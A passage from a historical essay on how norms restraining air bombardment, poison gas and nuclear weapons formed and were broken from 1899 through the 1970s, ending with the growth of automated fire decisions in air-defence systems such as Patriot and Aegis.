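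British delegates proposed the term "military objective", and the Americans, who had drafted a list of targets, complained that it left too much to the individual commander. Article 24 ended up with both a general definition and a list. British planners later preferred the definition, and argued in a paper on attacking German war industry, which Hanke cites, that it covered their plans. An American air force document that Hanke also cites went further and included "perhaps political capitals and centers of population" among military objectives.

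No government ratified the draft, including the six that had written it. Hanke notes that some scholars blamed bad faith, while others thought that lawyers of the 1920s had concentrated on outlawing war and neglected the rules for fighting it. British officials changed their minds about the rules. The Air Ministry recommended adopting them in July 1932, while diplomats in Geneva were discussing the abolition of bombing altogether. In 1936 Arthur Harris, who later led Britain's bombing of Germany, insisted that the rules bound no one because states had never accepted them. A Committee of Imperial Defence memorandum of March 1938 described "grave dangers" in any agreement that an enemy could easily violate.

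The draft was the text people turned to, even though it was unratified. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Air bombardment regulation* (1934) called it "the best thought so far" but noted that its rules never defined aerial bombardment.

### Abolition, except in outlying regions

The World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932, considered abolishing bombing from the air completely. Airliners could quickly be turned into bombers, so abolition seemed to require international control of civil aviation, which several governments would not accept. Britain also wanted an exception, and its draft convention of March 1933 would have abolished bombing "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions". Germany left the conference that October, and the talks petered out in 1934.

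The "outlying regions" were mostly British. The Royal Air Force had taken over control of Iraq in October 1922, two months before the jurists met at The Hague, and bombed rebellious villages instead of paying for large garrisons. France had bombed rebels in Morocco. The jurists discussed almost none of this and drew their examples from European cities. Some lawyers thought they were right to leave it out. Elbridge Colby, an American officer, argued in 1927 that the laws of war did not have to apply to peoples of "a different civilization".

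Lord Londonderry, the British air minister, told the House of Lords in 1935 that he had had great difficulty preserving the bomber at Geneva, even for use on the frontiers of India and the Middle East. Neville Chamberlain still defended the practice as prime minister in June 1938. The *Auckland Star*'s *Humanise Rules and Practices of War* (1938) reported his reply that critics did not know what safeguards the government imposed. Colonial bombing damaged the norm before any European war did. It gave Britain a reason to keep bombers, which could not be abolished without British support, and it taught an air force to regard bombing villages as routine administration.

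### Ethiopia, Spain and China

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935 and bombed towns and Red Cross field hospitals. When its aircraft hit a Swedish hospital that December, Italy called the attack a reprisal for the killing of a captured Italian airman and accused Ethiopian troops of misusing the red cross emblem. The League of Nations imposed limited economic sanctions for the invasion, but none for the bombing.

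In April 1937 German aircraft fighting for General Franco destroyed the Basque town of Guernica. Franco's side denied it and said that retreating Basques had set the town on fire. By the reasoning of the *Nicaragua* judgment, this lie supported the norm against bombing cities. Attackers became more open in 1938. In June the Labour MP Philip Noel-Baker told the House of Commons that Franco's side had threatened to bomb Barcelona every three hours until it surrendered. A Japanese spokesman had also told the press that air raids would show the Chinese "the futility of resistance". Another speaker estimated that 3,000 civilians had been killed in Canton, which Japanese aircraft had bombed twelve times in fourteen days. *Debating bombing and foreign intervention — III* (2011), on the history blog Airminded, reproduces the Canton figures, and an earlier part of the series has the threats.

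Noel-Baker argued that such bombing was already illegal. Chamberlain replied, in Airminded's account, that the old laws did not entirely meet the new circumstances, but he named three principles that applied in the air as they did on land and at sea. Britain took them to the League, whose Assembly adopted them on 30 September 1938:

- Intentionally bombing civilian populations is illegal.
- Airmen must aim at legitimate military objectives, and must be able to identify them.
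- They must attack these objectives in such a way that they do not bomb nearby civilians through negligence.

Only the first of the three principles was simple to apply, and the Assembly adopted all three merely as a "necessary basis for any subsequent regulations". The preamble was similarly contradictory. It stated that international law already condemned the practice and that the principle needed no reaffirmation, but also that the principle urgently needed special regulations.

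China's delegate, Wellington Koo, had gone further and asked states to stop supplying aviation materials to countries that bombed civilians. According to the New Zealand delegation's report, now in the National Library of New Zealand, Poland would not accept any text that condemned a particular case, even indirectly. German bombers attacked Poland eleven months later.

The League did sometimes name offenders. In September 1937 its Advisory Committee unanimously condemned Japan's raids on Chinese towns, according to a report in the National Library of New Zealand. In January 1939 its Council condemned air attacks on civilians in Republican Spain, according to a newspaper account reprinted in Papers Past's *League Resolutions*. But Germany, Italy and Japan, whose aircraft did the bombing, had all left the League. The Spectator's *The Bombing of Civilians* (1938) described the British proposals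 as having "little more than a melancholy academic interest". When an MP asked in March 1939 when the resolution would take effect, the government answered that practical steps were "under consideration", according to Hansard (1939), the record of Parliament.

### Conditional promises, September 1939

On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, Roosevelt (1939) asked every government that might fight to declare that its forces would "in no event, and under no circumstances" bomb civilians or unfortified cities from the air. Each government would make this promise on the condition that all its opponents kept the same rules.

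Hitler replied that he endorsed the request "unconditionally", but added that German restraint depended on opposing air forces observing the same rule. Hansard's *War and civilians German declarations* (1939) gives his full answer. In a joint declaration on 3 September, Britain and France welcomed the appeal and promised to spare civilians, but reserved the right to act as they saw fit if the enemy did not do the same (British government, 1939).

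Britain had also given its commanders detailed instructions, under which it was "clearly illegal to bombard a populated area in the hope of hitting" a target that airmen could not precisely locate. But in the covering letter, which Hanke found in the archives, the Air Ministry warned that the instructions did not necessarily represent British policy for the whole war. Lothian (1939), the British ambassador, gave Washington a summary and asked that it not be publicized. A government that expected to keep these limits had good reason to publish them, because doing so might have pressured Germany to match them.

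Each promise was therefore conditional on the other side's conduct. No neutral body had the authority to decide who had broken the rule first, so a belligerent that wanted to bomb a city could justify it simply by accusing the other side of breaking the rule.

### Who claimed to be answering whom

Germany bombed Warsaw before Roosevelt received his replies. A British minister told the Commons in 1943 that it had done so six times on 1 September alone (Hansard, 1943). Later in September 1939, Hitler's headquarters blamed the Poles in a communiqué that the American diplomat Kirk (1939) sent home from Berlin. It said that Polish authorities had turned towns into war zones by calling on civilians to resist there, and that German forces would now use every means to show them that resistance was futile. Some 20,000 to 25,000 civilians died in the siege, many of them from artillery fire.

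The United States was the most important neutral country. In his *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians* (1939), Roosevelt said he was "deeply shocked". In December he discouraged American companies from selling aircraft to nations that bombed civilians, but he did not impose a legal ban (*Statement Discouraging the Sale of Airplanes to Belligerents Who Bomb Civilians*, 1939).

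In the west both sides held back. Wrage notes in *Compliance with Aerial Bombing Norms* that the British would not even bomb German warships in dry dock for fear of killing civilians. The British wanted American sympathy, while Hitler hoped the threat of bombing would lead Britain to settle.

On 10 May 1940, the day Germany attacked France and the Low Countries, German bombers that had lost their way hit the German city of Freiburg and killed 57 people. Germany blamed the Allies, and its propaganda later cited the raid as proof that they had started bombing civilians. On 14 May German aircraft destroyed the centre of Rotterdam while officers were still negotiating the city's surrender. The raid killed perhaps 650 to 900 people, although Allied newspapers reported 30,000. Germany defended it as support for troops attacking a defended city. The next day the British War Cabinet allowed bombers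 to attack industry and railways in the Ruhr. Ministers had been discussing this before Rotterdam, partly to draw German aircraft away from France, but the raid made the decision easier to defend.

On 24 August 1940 German crews bombed central London, probably by mistake, since Hitler had reserved the decision to attack the city for himself. Churchill retaliated by sending bombers to Berlin the following night. On 4 September Hitler told a Berlin audience that he had put up with British night raids for three months without replying, and threatened to wipe out British cities. Mass raids on London began three days later, which Hitler claimed were retaliation for the bombing of Berlin and the Ruhr. In November Germany presented its raid on Coventry as retaliation for a British raid on Munich, and in December Britain attacked the centre of Mannheim in retaliation for Coventry. By May 1941 German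 bombing had killed more than 40,000 people in Britain.

None of these raids made the enemy stop, and each gave the other side its next justification.

Britain took its decisive step toward bombing cities because crews who could not find a factory at night could usually find a large city. A report for Churchill in August 1941 found that, of the aircraft that attacked their targets, only one in three came within five miles, as Wrage recounts. On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry directed Bomber Command to concentrate on "the morale of the enemy civil population", especially industrial workers. Charles Portal, the chief of the air staff, specified the next day that crews should aim at built-up areas and not at dockyards or aircraft factories. Nobody presented this order as a reprisal, and it broke the first of the three principles that Britain had taken to the League less than four years earlier.

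In public, British ministers went on saying that the targets were military and industrial. In 1943 Harris urged the Air Ministry to state openly that the aim was to destroy German cities and kill German workers, but it refused. Wrage cites opinion surveys showing that in 1944 most Britons still believed the raids were directed only against military targets.

### Hamburg, Dresden and Tokyo

British and American aircraft bombed Hamburg between 24 July and 3 August 1943, and incendiaries started a firestorm on the night of 27 July. Estimates of the dead range from about 34,000 to 43,000. The two air forces bombed Dresden from 13 to 15 February 1945. A commission of historians reported in 2010 that 22,700 to 25,000 people died there, while Nazi propaganda had claimed as many as 200,000. American bombers burned much of eastern Tokyo on the night of 9 March 1945. Estimates of the dead start at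 about 80,000, and *'The most humane of all weapons'* (Goddard and Larkin, 2023) puts the toll above 100,000. For Germany as a whole, the paper gives more than 600,000 deaths from British and American strategic bombing, while other historians estimate 350,000 to 400,000.

Officials still felt they had to justify bombing cities. After Dresden, a news agency reported that the Allies had adopted deliberate terror bombing, and the American military denied it. In March 1945 Churchill drafted a memo questioning the bombing of German cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror, though under other pretexts", then withdrew it when the air staff objected. American commanders defended the Tokyo raid by saying that small workshops in people's homes supplied the war factories. By that argument, nearly any working-class district could count as a military objective.

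### Was there a norm to destroy?

Wrage thinks there was a norm against bombing cities, which belligerents "first sustained, however tenuously", then broke in limited ways and finally abandoned. In this account, the norm rested on a widely held belief that killing innocent people was wrong, and restraint lasted while that belief, both sides' interests and the poor quality of their bombers all favored it.

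Poland is the strongest evidence against this view. The German air force held back over Britain and France in the same month that it bombed Warsaw, under the same promise to Roosevelt. Britain and France could bomb German cities in return and Poland could not, which explains the difference better than any belief about civilians does. Germany had some justification for bombing Warsaw, since Polish troops were defending the city, but that could not justify bombing all the open towns that Poland accused it of attacking.

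Before the war, Germany, Japan and Italy were outside the League, no government had ratified the 1923 rules, and Britain had privately kept its options open. Goddard and Larkin add that people between the wars disagreed about the moral standard itself. Some argued that threatening to attack civilians was the more ethical policy because it could prevent wars or end them quickly.

Belligerents nevertheless behaved as though a broader principle existed. They denied bombing civilians, called it an accident, or said the enemy had done it first, and hardly anyone claimed a general right to do it. They shared what Stimmer calls a frame, that nobody may attack civilians as such, but disputed what it required when the civilians made shells or lived beside a railway yard. *To Bomb or Not To Bomb* (Baker, 2023) concludes that the norm against bombing civilians to break their morale became very weak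 in both world wars but never died, and that outside enforcement best explains its strength. The most powerful state often weakened the norm.

The evidence fits the view that a principle had formed but had not yet become a rule for aircraft. There was no agreement on what airmen might bomb for the Second World War to destroy. Earlier bombing did more to rule out the complete ban that delegates had accepted in 1899. After air forces had used bombers in the First World War and the colonies, few experts called for abolition, and the attempt in Geneva failed.

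### No trials, and a treaty in 1977

The Nuremberg Charter listed the "wanton destruction of cities" as a war crime, but Allied prosecutors did not charge German leaders over the air raids on Britain. Telford Taylor, the chief American prosecutor in the later Nuremberg trials, explained that there was no basis for charging Germans or Japanese because both sides had bombed cities, the Allies far more successfully. The law was also uncertain, since no treaty defined which targets could lawfully be bombed from the air. Dönitz's judges recorded that he had broken a rule, though they declined to punish him for it. The courts left no comparable ruling on bombing, and the victors avoided a judgment on their own conduct.

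Governments were slow to return to the subject of bombing cities. In 1949 the International Law Commission declined to revise the laws of war, reasoning that war was now illegal. The Geneva Conventions of that year mainly protected civilians in enemy hands, and governments shelved the draft limits on bombing that the ICRC produced in 1956. Meanwhile, the atomic attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had led to a separate norm against using nuclear weapons. Public anger at American bombing in Korea and Vietnam helped revive the issue, and a conference in Geneva finally adopted Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions on 8 June 1977.

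Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians, violence whose main purpose is to spread terror among them, and indiscriminate attacks. It forbids treating several separate military objectives in a city as a single target, which is how area bombing worked. It also forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 52 replaces the 1923 list with a two-part test. A military objective must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

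Parts of the written norm contradicted what air forces had done in the 1940s. But its drafters also accepted that lawful attacks may kill civilians, which fits the emphasis on careful targeting that Goddard and Larkin trace to American airmen.

Article 51 also bans reprisals against civilians, which removes the excuse both sides had used from 1940. Major military powers hesitated to accept the ban. The United States, Britain, France, Iraq, Iran and Israel had not ratified the Protocol by the Gulf War of 1991, although Guisández Gómez judges that the forces in that war complied acceptably with the law. The United States still has not ratified it. Britain ratified it in 1998 but reserved the right to take otherwise prohibited measures if an enemy made serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians.

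## Poison gas and nuclear weapons: early use that did not become accepted

Armies used poison gas on a large scale in the First World War. In the Second World War, the main powers together held about 250,000 tons of it but never used it in battle against an enemy that could retaliate with gas. The United States destroyed two cities with nuclear weapons in August 1945, and no government has used one in war since. Early use therefore does not always destroy a new norm against a weapon.

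### The ban on gas shells

The 1899 Hague Peace Conference, which banned bombing from balloons, also adopted a ban on gas. Its *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* prohibited parties from firing any projectile "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The ban applied only between parties, and it lapsed if a country outside the declaration joined the war. Alfred Mahan, the American naval delegate, saw no sense in being squeamish about gas when navies could torpedo a ship at night and drown its crew, and the United States did not join the declaration.

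No army had gas shells in 1899, so states gave up no existing weapon by promising not to use them. The political scientist Richard Price thinks the promise still mattered a good deal, because it set gas apart from other weapons before any general had come to depend on it. The separate Hague rules on land warfare also banned poison. Over the next fifteen years, lawyers explaining that ban wrote mostly about poisoned wells and food, and hardly any considered gas drifting over a trench.

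French troops tried tear-gas grenades in August 1914, and German gunners fired irritant shells at the British in October and at the Russians in January 1915. The shells had little effect. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the German general staff, later wrote that ordinary weapons had "often failed completely" against trenches, so the army had to find a superior weapon (*Persistent Fire* quotes the passage). On 22 April 1915, German troops opened 5,730 cylinders along six kilometres of front near Ypres in Belgium and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine towards French and Algerian soldiers who had no masks. The Germans took some 1,800 prisoners and 51 guns, but they had too few reserves to advance further.

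Germany had released the gas from cylinders rather than projectiles. On 18 May a member of the House of Commons asked whether any convention covered gas released without projectiles. According to Hansard (1915), Harold Tennant, a junior war minister, conceded that the declaration mentioned only projectiles but said its object was obviously to stop the spreading of gas by any means.

The German government also argued that its enemies had used gas first. A press report issued in June, the *German Statement on the Use of Poison Gas* (1915), printed a French War Ministry memo of 21 February about shells with "stupefying gases". This was a weak case for a reprisal, since German gunners had fired irritant shells months earlier. But by claiming a reprisal, the government conceded that there was a rule, on the reasoning of the *Nicaragua* judgment. Fritz Haber, the chemist who ran the gas programme,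 testified in 1923 that Falkenhayn had apparently reviewed the law himself and had no doubt that his orders were legal. The historian Isabel Hull found no documents that explain the decision, only justifications that officials wrote afterwards.

### Three years of imitation

Two days after the attack, Rudolf Binding, a German officer, predicted in his diary that the whole world would rage about it and then copy it. The reaction was milder than he expected. Sir John French, the British commander, accused Germany of breaking its Hague promises, but historians have found no formal protest by France, and the United States, still neutral, made none either.

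Britain took five months to copy Germany's use of chlorine gas, and the cabinet approved it only after several meetings. One British officer, quoted in *Persistent Fire*, argued that if Britain could win only by "copying the enemy in his choice of weapons", it must not refuse. At Loos on 25 September 1915, the British released chlorine in almost still air. Some of the gas hung around their own trenches, and in three days it injured 2,639 of their men and killed seven.

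After that, each side looked for gases and methods that would beat the other's masks. Germany introduced phosgene in December 1915 and mustard gas, which burns the skin and lingers on the ground for days, in July 1917. In the first three weeks of mustard shelling, the British suffered 14,276 gas casualties. By the armistice, about half of German artillery ammunition contained gas, compared with about a third of French and a quarter of British ammunition.

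Estimates of the total amount of gas used in the First World War run to well over 100,000 tonnes. 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* puts casualties, killed and wounded together, at 496,000 for France, Germany, Britain and the United States, the four countries with dependable figures. That count excludes Russia, and older totals of about 1.3 million depend heavily on Russian figures that historians dispute.

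Gas killed under 5 per cent of the men exposed to it, and artillery killed far more soldiers than any other weapon, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Poison Gas in World War I* (2013). Yet gas inspired Wilfred Owen's poetry and John Singer Sargent's painting in a way that shellfire did not. The institute attributes this partly to the novelty of gas.

In 1918 the German jurist Josef Kohler argued that because both sides had used gas, the prohibition no longer existed. Governments did not adopt his view. When the International Committee of the Red Cross asked the belligerents in February 1918 to give up gas, the Allies defended their own use of it as a reprisal, and by 1929 Germany had ratified a treaty based on the premise that gas had been illegal all along.

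### The Geneva Protocol

The 1925 Geneva Protocol was the third attempt to ban poison gas after the war. First, the Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to make or import it, on the stated ground that its use was already prohibited, but the Allies accepted no such limit on themselves. In 1922 the five powers at the Washington conference agreed not to use gas against one another, but they put the promise in the same treaty as Elihu Root's submarine rules. France refused to ratify the treaty because of those rules, so the gas ban never took effect.

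At a 1925 conference in Geneva on the arms trade, the American delegation proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. Countries without a chemical industry objected because the ban would leave gas to those who could make it at home. According to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, delegates who wanted to control toxic chemicals also found that factories needed many of them for ordinary purposes. The conference settled for a ban on use, with wording taken from the 1922 Washington treaty.

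The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 opens by stating that "the general opinion of the civilized world" has justly condemned gas. It bans the use in war of asphyxiating, poisonous "or other" gases, any similar liquid, material or device, and bacteriological weapons. It omits the 1899 text's references to projectiles and their sole object, which German lawyers had exploited. The Protocol does not restrict making or storing gas, and it sets no penalties. On joining, France, the Soviet Union and Britain reserved the right to use gas against states outside the Protocol and against any enemy that used it first, or whose allies did. Between the major powers, the Protocol was therefore in effect a promise not to use gas first. This was much weaker than the preamble's condemnation but easier to keep, because states could still retaliate with gas against a violator.

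The treaty on gas let every army go on stockpiling it, and could easily have failed as the London Protocol on submarines did. Princeton SPIA's *New Technologies and Norms of War* (2020) attributes the difference partly to what people said about gas at home. Governments had denounced gas in their wartime propaganda. Campaigning after the war kept the public afraid of it, though not everyone involved intended this, and nobody kept up a comparable fear of submarines. Gertrud Woker, a Swiss chemist, wrote a book about the coming gas war for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Amos Fries, head of the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service, also told Americans how powerful gas was, because he was lobbying to keep his service alive.

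### Ethiopia and China

Italy had ratified the Protocol in 1928, and Ethiopia joined in 1935. From December 1935, Italian aircraft dropped and sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and villages, using several hundred tonnes by most estimates. Italy at first denied this and later called it a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities. Emperor Haile Selassie described the effects to the League of Nations in June 1936, and the League lifted its sanctions against Italy the following month. Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China from 1937. In May 1938 the League's Council recalled that international law condemned the use of toxic gas, but took no further action.

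Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas, and no great power did so for them. The Protocol gave little protection to a country that had no gas and no ally with gas. But other governments did not conclude that gas was now acceptable. They prepared for gas attacks, and Britain handed out some 38 million gas masks in 1938.

### Why the main powers held back

American Heritage's *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985) puts wartime production of poison gas at about 135,000 tons in the United States, 70,000 in Germany, 40,000 in Britain and 7,500 in Japan. No American president between the wars persuaded the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol, so the United States was not legally bound by it. Historians have offered four main reasons for the restraint in using gas: fear of retaliation, armies' dislike of gas, doubts about its usefulness, and stigma.

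Fear of retaliation explains well why neither side used gas in combat in Europe. In May 1942 Churchill publicly warned Hitler that Britain would gas German cities if Germany gassed the Russians. Henry Stimson, by then the US secretary of war, thought "the only deterrent is fear of our retaliation", though he would have preferred to say nothing in public. Late in 1943, after heavy losses at Tarawa in the Pacific, General William Porter of the Chemical Warfare Service begged the army to gas the Japanese, who could not have hit back effectively. General Thomas Handy of the operations staff refused because it might give Germany an excuse to gas the troops who would land in France the next summer. After the war an army expert estimated that German gas could have delayed those landings by six months. Hitler, who had been gassed himself in 1918, never ordered such an attack, probably because he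 feared retaliation by Allied bombers.

The usefulness of gas is harder to separate from officers' attitudes toward it. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the US Navy, held that no gas was as effective as the same weight of high explosive. Legro argues that such attitudes decided whether gas was used, as they had decided how the German navy used its submarines. The British and German armies of the 1930s had planned for wars in which gas would mostly get in the way.

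Churchill felt little of the stigma against gas. In the summer of 1944, with German V-1 flying bombs falling on England, he told his advisers that he wanted to "drench the cities of the Ruhr" with gas if it would shorten the war by a year. He thought moral objections absurd. In the last war, he wrote, everybody had used gas without complaint from the Church while regarding the bombing of open cities as forbidden, and now everybody bombed cities as a matter of course. He considered it a question of fashion, like the length of women's skirts. His military advisers turned him down on practical grounds, arguing that gas would take aircraft away from ordinary bombing, would not be decisive, and would bring retaliation. Churchill grumbled that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time", but he gave way.

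By mid-1945 the main practical objections had weakened. Germany had surrendered on 8 May, and Japan had little gas and no control of the air. On 29 May General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, proposed to Stimson that American troops use gas, possibly mustard, on the last pockets of Japanese soldiers dug into caves. Marshall said the gas need not be the newest or most potent kind and was no less humane than phosphorus and flamethrowers. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded in the Pacific, was willing to gas Japan itself. In June the army's operations staff backed Marshall in a paper, acknowledging that gas would erode moral restraints but arguing that an enemy in any future war would use it on the first day regardless. Polls showed close to 40 per cent of Americans in favour, up from about a quarter in 1943, and the staff thought that "a program of education" could win over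 more.

Marshall apparently never took the proposal to President Truman. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, had replied that Roosevelt had ruled out first use. In June 1943 Roosevelt had publicly promised that the United States would not use gas unless its enemies did so first. American Heritage argues that his known opposition to gas had kept most planners from considering it seriously at all. Truman would have had to either reverse the pledge openly or invent a Japanese attack, and according to a top-secret army report, a faked attack was unlikely to stay hidden for long.

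The Pacific in 1945 is therefore the best evidence that stigma restrained the use of gas, but it is limited evidence because Marshall called gas useful, never necessary, and the war ended in August, before the invasion that might have changed his mind. Stigma meant that generals needed the president's permission to use gas, and a much better argument than they needed for napalm, but Marshall, MacArthur and Churchill all still considered using it.

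The ban applied only on the battlefield. Germany murdered Jews in gas chambers for years while keeping its armies from using gas. When petitioners asked Roosevelt to threaten Germany with gas unless the killing stopped, the Joint Chiefs of Staff answered that this was outside their responsibility.

Later users of poison gas also attacked enemies who could not respond equally. Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s, and Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurds in the 1980s. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the Norm Against Chemical Weapons* finds that states renewed their commitment after each breach, until the ban became customary law that binds everyone. The response could be slow, and the Security Council did very little about Iraq at the time. But the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, banned production and stockpiling, which the negotiators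 of 1925 had been unable to do.

### Two bombs and then none

At the same meeting of 29 May 1945 where he argued for gas, Marshall hesitated over the atomic bomb. He suggested dropping it first on a purely military target, such as a naval base, and then on factory districts only after warning people to leave. Two days later a high-level advisory group decided that the best target would be a vital war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses. A norm restrained the use of gas in 1945, but none restrained the use of the bomb. No treaty mentioned it, no president had made a promise about it, and hardly anyone knew it existed.

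Newman, writing in the rhetoric journal *Poroi*, judges that Hiroshima and Nagasaki brought more intense condemnation than either gas or earlier bombing. Condemnation built slowly in the United States, where 85 per cent of people polled in August 1945 approved of the attacks. But on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki was bombed, Truman stopped further atomic bombing unless he expressly ordered it. According to Henry Wallace's diary, he told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. He later described the bomb as "far worse than gas or biological warfare" because it killed civilians wholesale.

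*The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), by the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, gives the best-known explanation of what followed. She defines the taboo as a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, not just the fact that nobody has done it. In her account, the belief hardly existed in 1945 but grew over the next decade out of public horror, antinuclear campaigns and diplomacy at the United Nations. American leaders at first saw it as a nuisance, because violating it would hurt their standing with allies and voters. By the Vietnam War they took it for granted, and by the 1991 Gulf War most regarded nuclear use as out of the question.

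The obvious alternative explanation is deterrence. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and after that any nuclear attack risked another in return. Tannenwald replies that nuclear powers also held back against enemies who had no bomb. The United States did so in Korea and Vietnam, though it lost tens of thousands of soldiers in each war. Britain did so in the Falklands in 1982, and Argentina evidently had not expected a nuclear response when it invaded.

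Her opponents have answers, particularly on Korea. In 1950 the United States had only about 300 bombs and wanted to keep them for a possible war with the Soviet Union. North Korea had few targets worth using one on, and even a conventional Soviet attack on western Europe was a serious threat. T. V. Paul, another political scientist, accepts that there is a restraint but calls it a tradition. He thinks it rests largely on prudence, because leaders worried about their reputations and about setting a precedent that would make it easier for others to use the bomb against them.

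Private records are useful evidence here because officials had no reason to feign respect for a taboo when they spoke among themselves. The minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953 record President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreeing that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. That October their administration adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons as being as available for use as other munitions, and in 1955 Eisenhower told reporters he saw no reason not to use them on military targets as one would use a bullet. He tried to make the bomb an ordinary weapon and failed, even though the Soviet Union could then do comparatively little damage to the United States itself. I infer from the minutes' wording that something other than deterrence was in his way, though he plainly did not share the belief behind the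 taboo.

The evidence from 1991 is more ambiguous than Tannenwald's account suggests. The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, asked for a study of nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops. General Colin Powell wrote in his memoirs that the results removed any doubt he still had that such weapons were impractical on a battlefield, and that he had the study destroyed. His stated objection was practical, but since he had the study destroyed, he seems to have had other concerns too.

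### Asking the American public

If the nuclear taboo is a belief, surveys should be able to detect it. In an influential experiment published in 2013, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino had Americans read a mock news story about a terrorist nuclear laboratory in Syria, and varied how likely a nuclear and a conventional strike were to destroy it. When both were equally likely to work, only about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike had a 90 per cent chance of success and the conventional strike 45 per cent, about half did.

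Sagan and Valentino went further in 2017 with a survey scenario modelled on 1945. In it, the United States has invaded Iran after an attack on an American ship, and the advance has stalled. The president can fight on and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on a city, killing 100,000 civilians to shock Iran into surrender. A little over half of respondents preferred the bomb, and nearly half did when it would kill two million.

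Lauren Sukin, David Allison and Stephen Herzog report a very different result in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* They showed more than 1,000 Americans hypothetical strikes in support of Japan in a war with Russia or China, varying the weapon, its chance of success and how destructive it would be. Respondents preferred cyber operations and conventional strikes, followed by cluster munitions, with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons last. Offered a highly effective nuclear strike or a conventional one seven times as likely to fail, 76 per cent chose the conventional strike. A strike with few deaths and a 65 per cent chance of success drew 23 percentage points more support than one with many deaths and a 95 per cent chance.

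These results conflict less than they seem to. If the seven-to-one comparison used those same success rates, the conventional strike still worked about two times in three, whereas in the Syrian scenario it usually failed. Respondents in the Japanese scenario also did not have to weigh the lives of foreign civilians against a stated number of American deaths. Together, the experiments show a real aversion to nuclear weapons that survives a moderate military disadvantage, but that about half of Americans would abandon if the alternative were bad enough. The public's aversion therefore seems weaker than a taboo in Tannenwald's full sense. The aversion may be stronger among officials, but nobody has been able to test them in the same way.

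### What submarines and bombing lacked

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that enemies can settle on "no gas" without communicating, while "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and on whom. The same goes for nuclear weapons. The submarine and bombing rules both required judgments that a belligerent could bend, such as whether a ship with a gun on its stern was still a merchant ship, or whether a district full of workshops was a military objective. Lost bomber crews could also break the promises of 1939 by accident, but dropping mustard gas by mistake is much harder.

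The boundary between banned and permitted weapons was not always clear. Shortly before the Normandy landings, British military chiefs worried that Eisenhower's plan to use white phosphorus would breach the Protocol, because it was legal for making smoke but perhaps illegal against people. In the 1950s, small nuclear weapons threatened to make the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons similarly unclear. In 1964, President Johnson declared that there was "no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon".

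Nuclear weapons received wide publicity sooner after their first use than gas did. Truman announced the Hiroshima bomb within a day, and John Hersey's account of six survivors reached a mass readership in 1946. During the First World War, newspapers printed little about gas. Austrian papers celebrated the victory on the Isonzo in October 1917 without mentioning the gas that had opened the way. Most of the public argument about gas came after 1918, from people who knew the weapon at first hand. Campaigners had less public information about submarine warfare and bombing in the Second World War, because the American submarine order was secret and British ministers denied that their bombers were aiming at cities.

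Regret played a limited role in restraining later use. Truman defended Hiroshima for the rest of his life, and Churchill had no regrets about gas. Fear was more common, and it led governments to take control of these weapons away from the people who would fire them. In the United States, a 1946 law gave custody of nuclear weapons to a civilian agency, and a 1948 policy paper reserved the decision to use them for the president. By contrast, a submarine captain or bomber crew under wartime orders could break the older rules on submarine warfare and bombing at any time.

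## Automated air defence and the quiet lowering of human control

While American presidents kept the decision to use nuclear weapons, their armed forces were giving computers parts of more routine decisions about air defence. In the 1950s the United States built SAGE, a computer network to defend North America against bombers. At first it showed operators which weapons could reach an incoming aircraft, and the operators gave the order. Later it could send updates straight to the firing units, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021). From the 1960s navies worried about low-flying anti-ship missiles, which could arrive faster than sailors could react. By the late 1970s the American Phalanx, a gun that defends a ship at close range, could track and fire at them automatically.

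According to *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025), some 89 states now operate air defences of some kind. Most of the automation in these systems came decades before diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons, and no international rule set how much of the work a person had to do.

### Who fires, the crew or the computer

An air defence system uses radar to detect an object and calculate its speed and course. Software then classifies the object, called a "track", as an aircraft or a type of missile, based on its movement, its origin and whether it keeps to approved air routes. The system also sends a radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft should answer with a code. A missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because its equipment may be broken. If there are several threats, the software ranks them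 before a launcher fires.

In manual operation, a person authorises each launch. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who began working on the Patriot missile system in the late 1970s, describes its two more automated modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the computer does much of the work but will not fire until the operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it. Under defined conditions, Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, can also attack without a person triggering each shot, according to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026).

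A contractor's engineer told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there in a nuclear war would have been hostile. Patriot works lower down, in airspace it shares with friendly jets and airliners, and Hawley found in early studies that its software was too "brittle" to handle ambiguous cases. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

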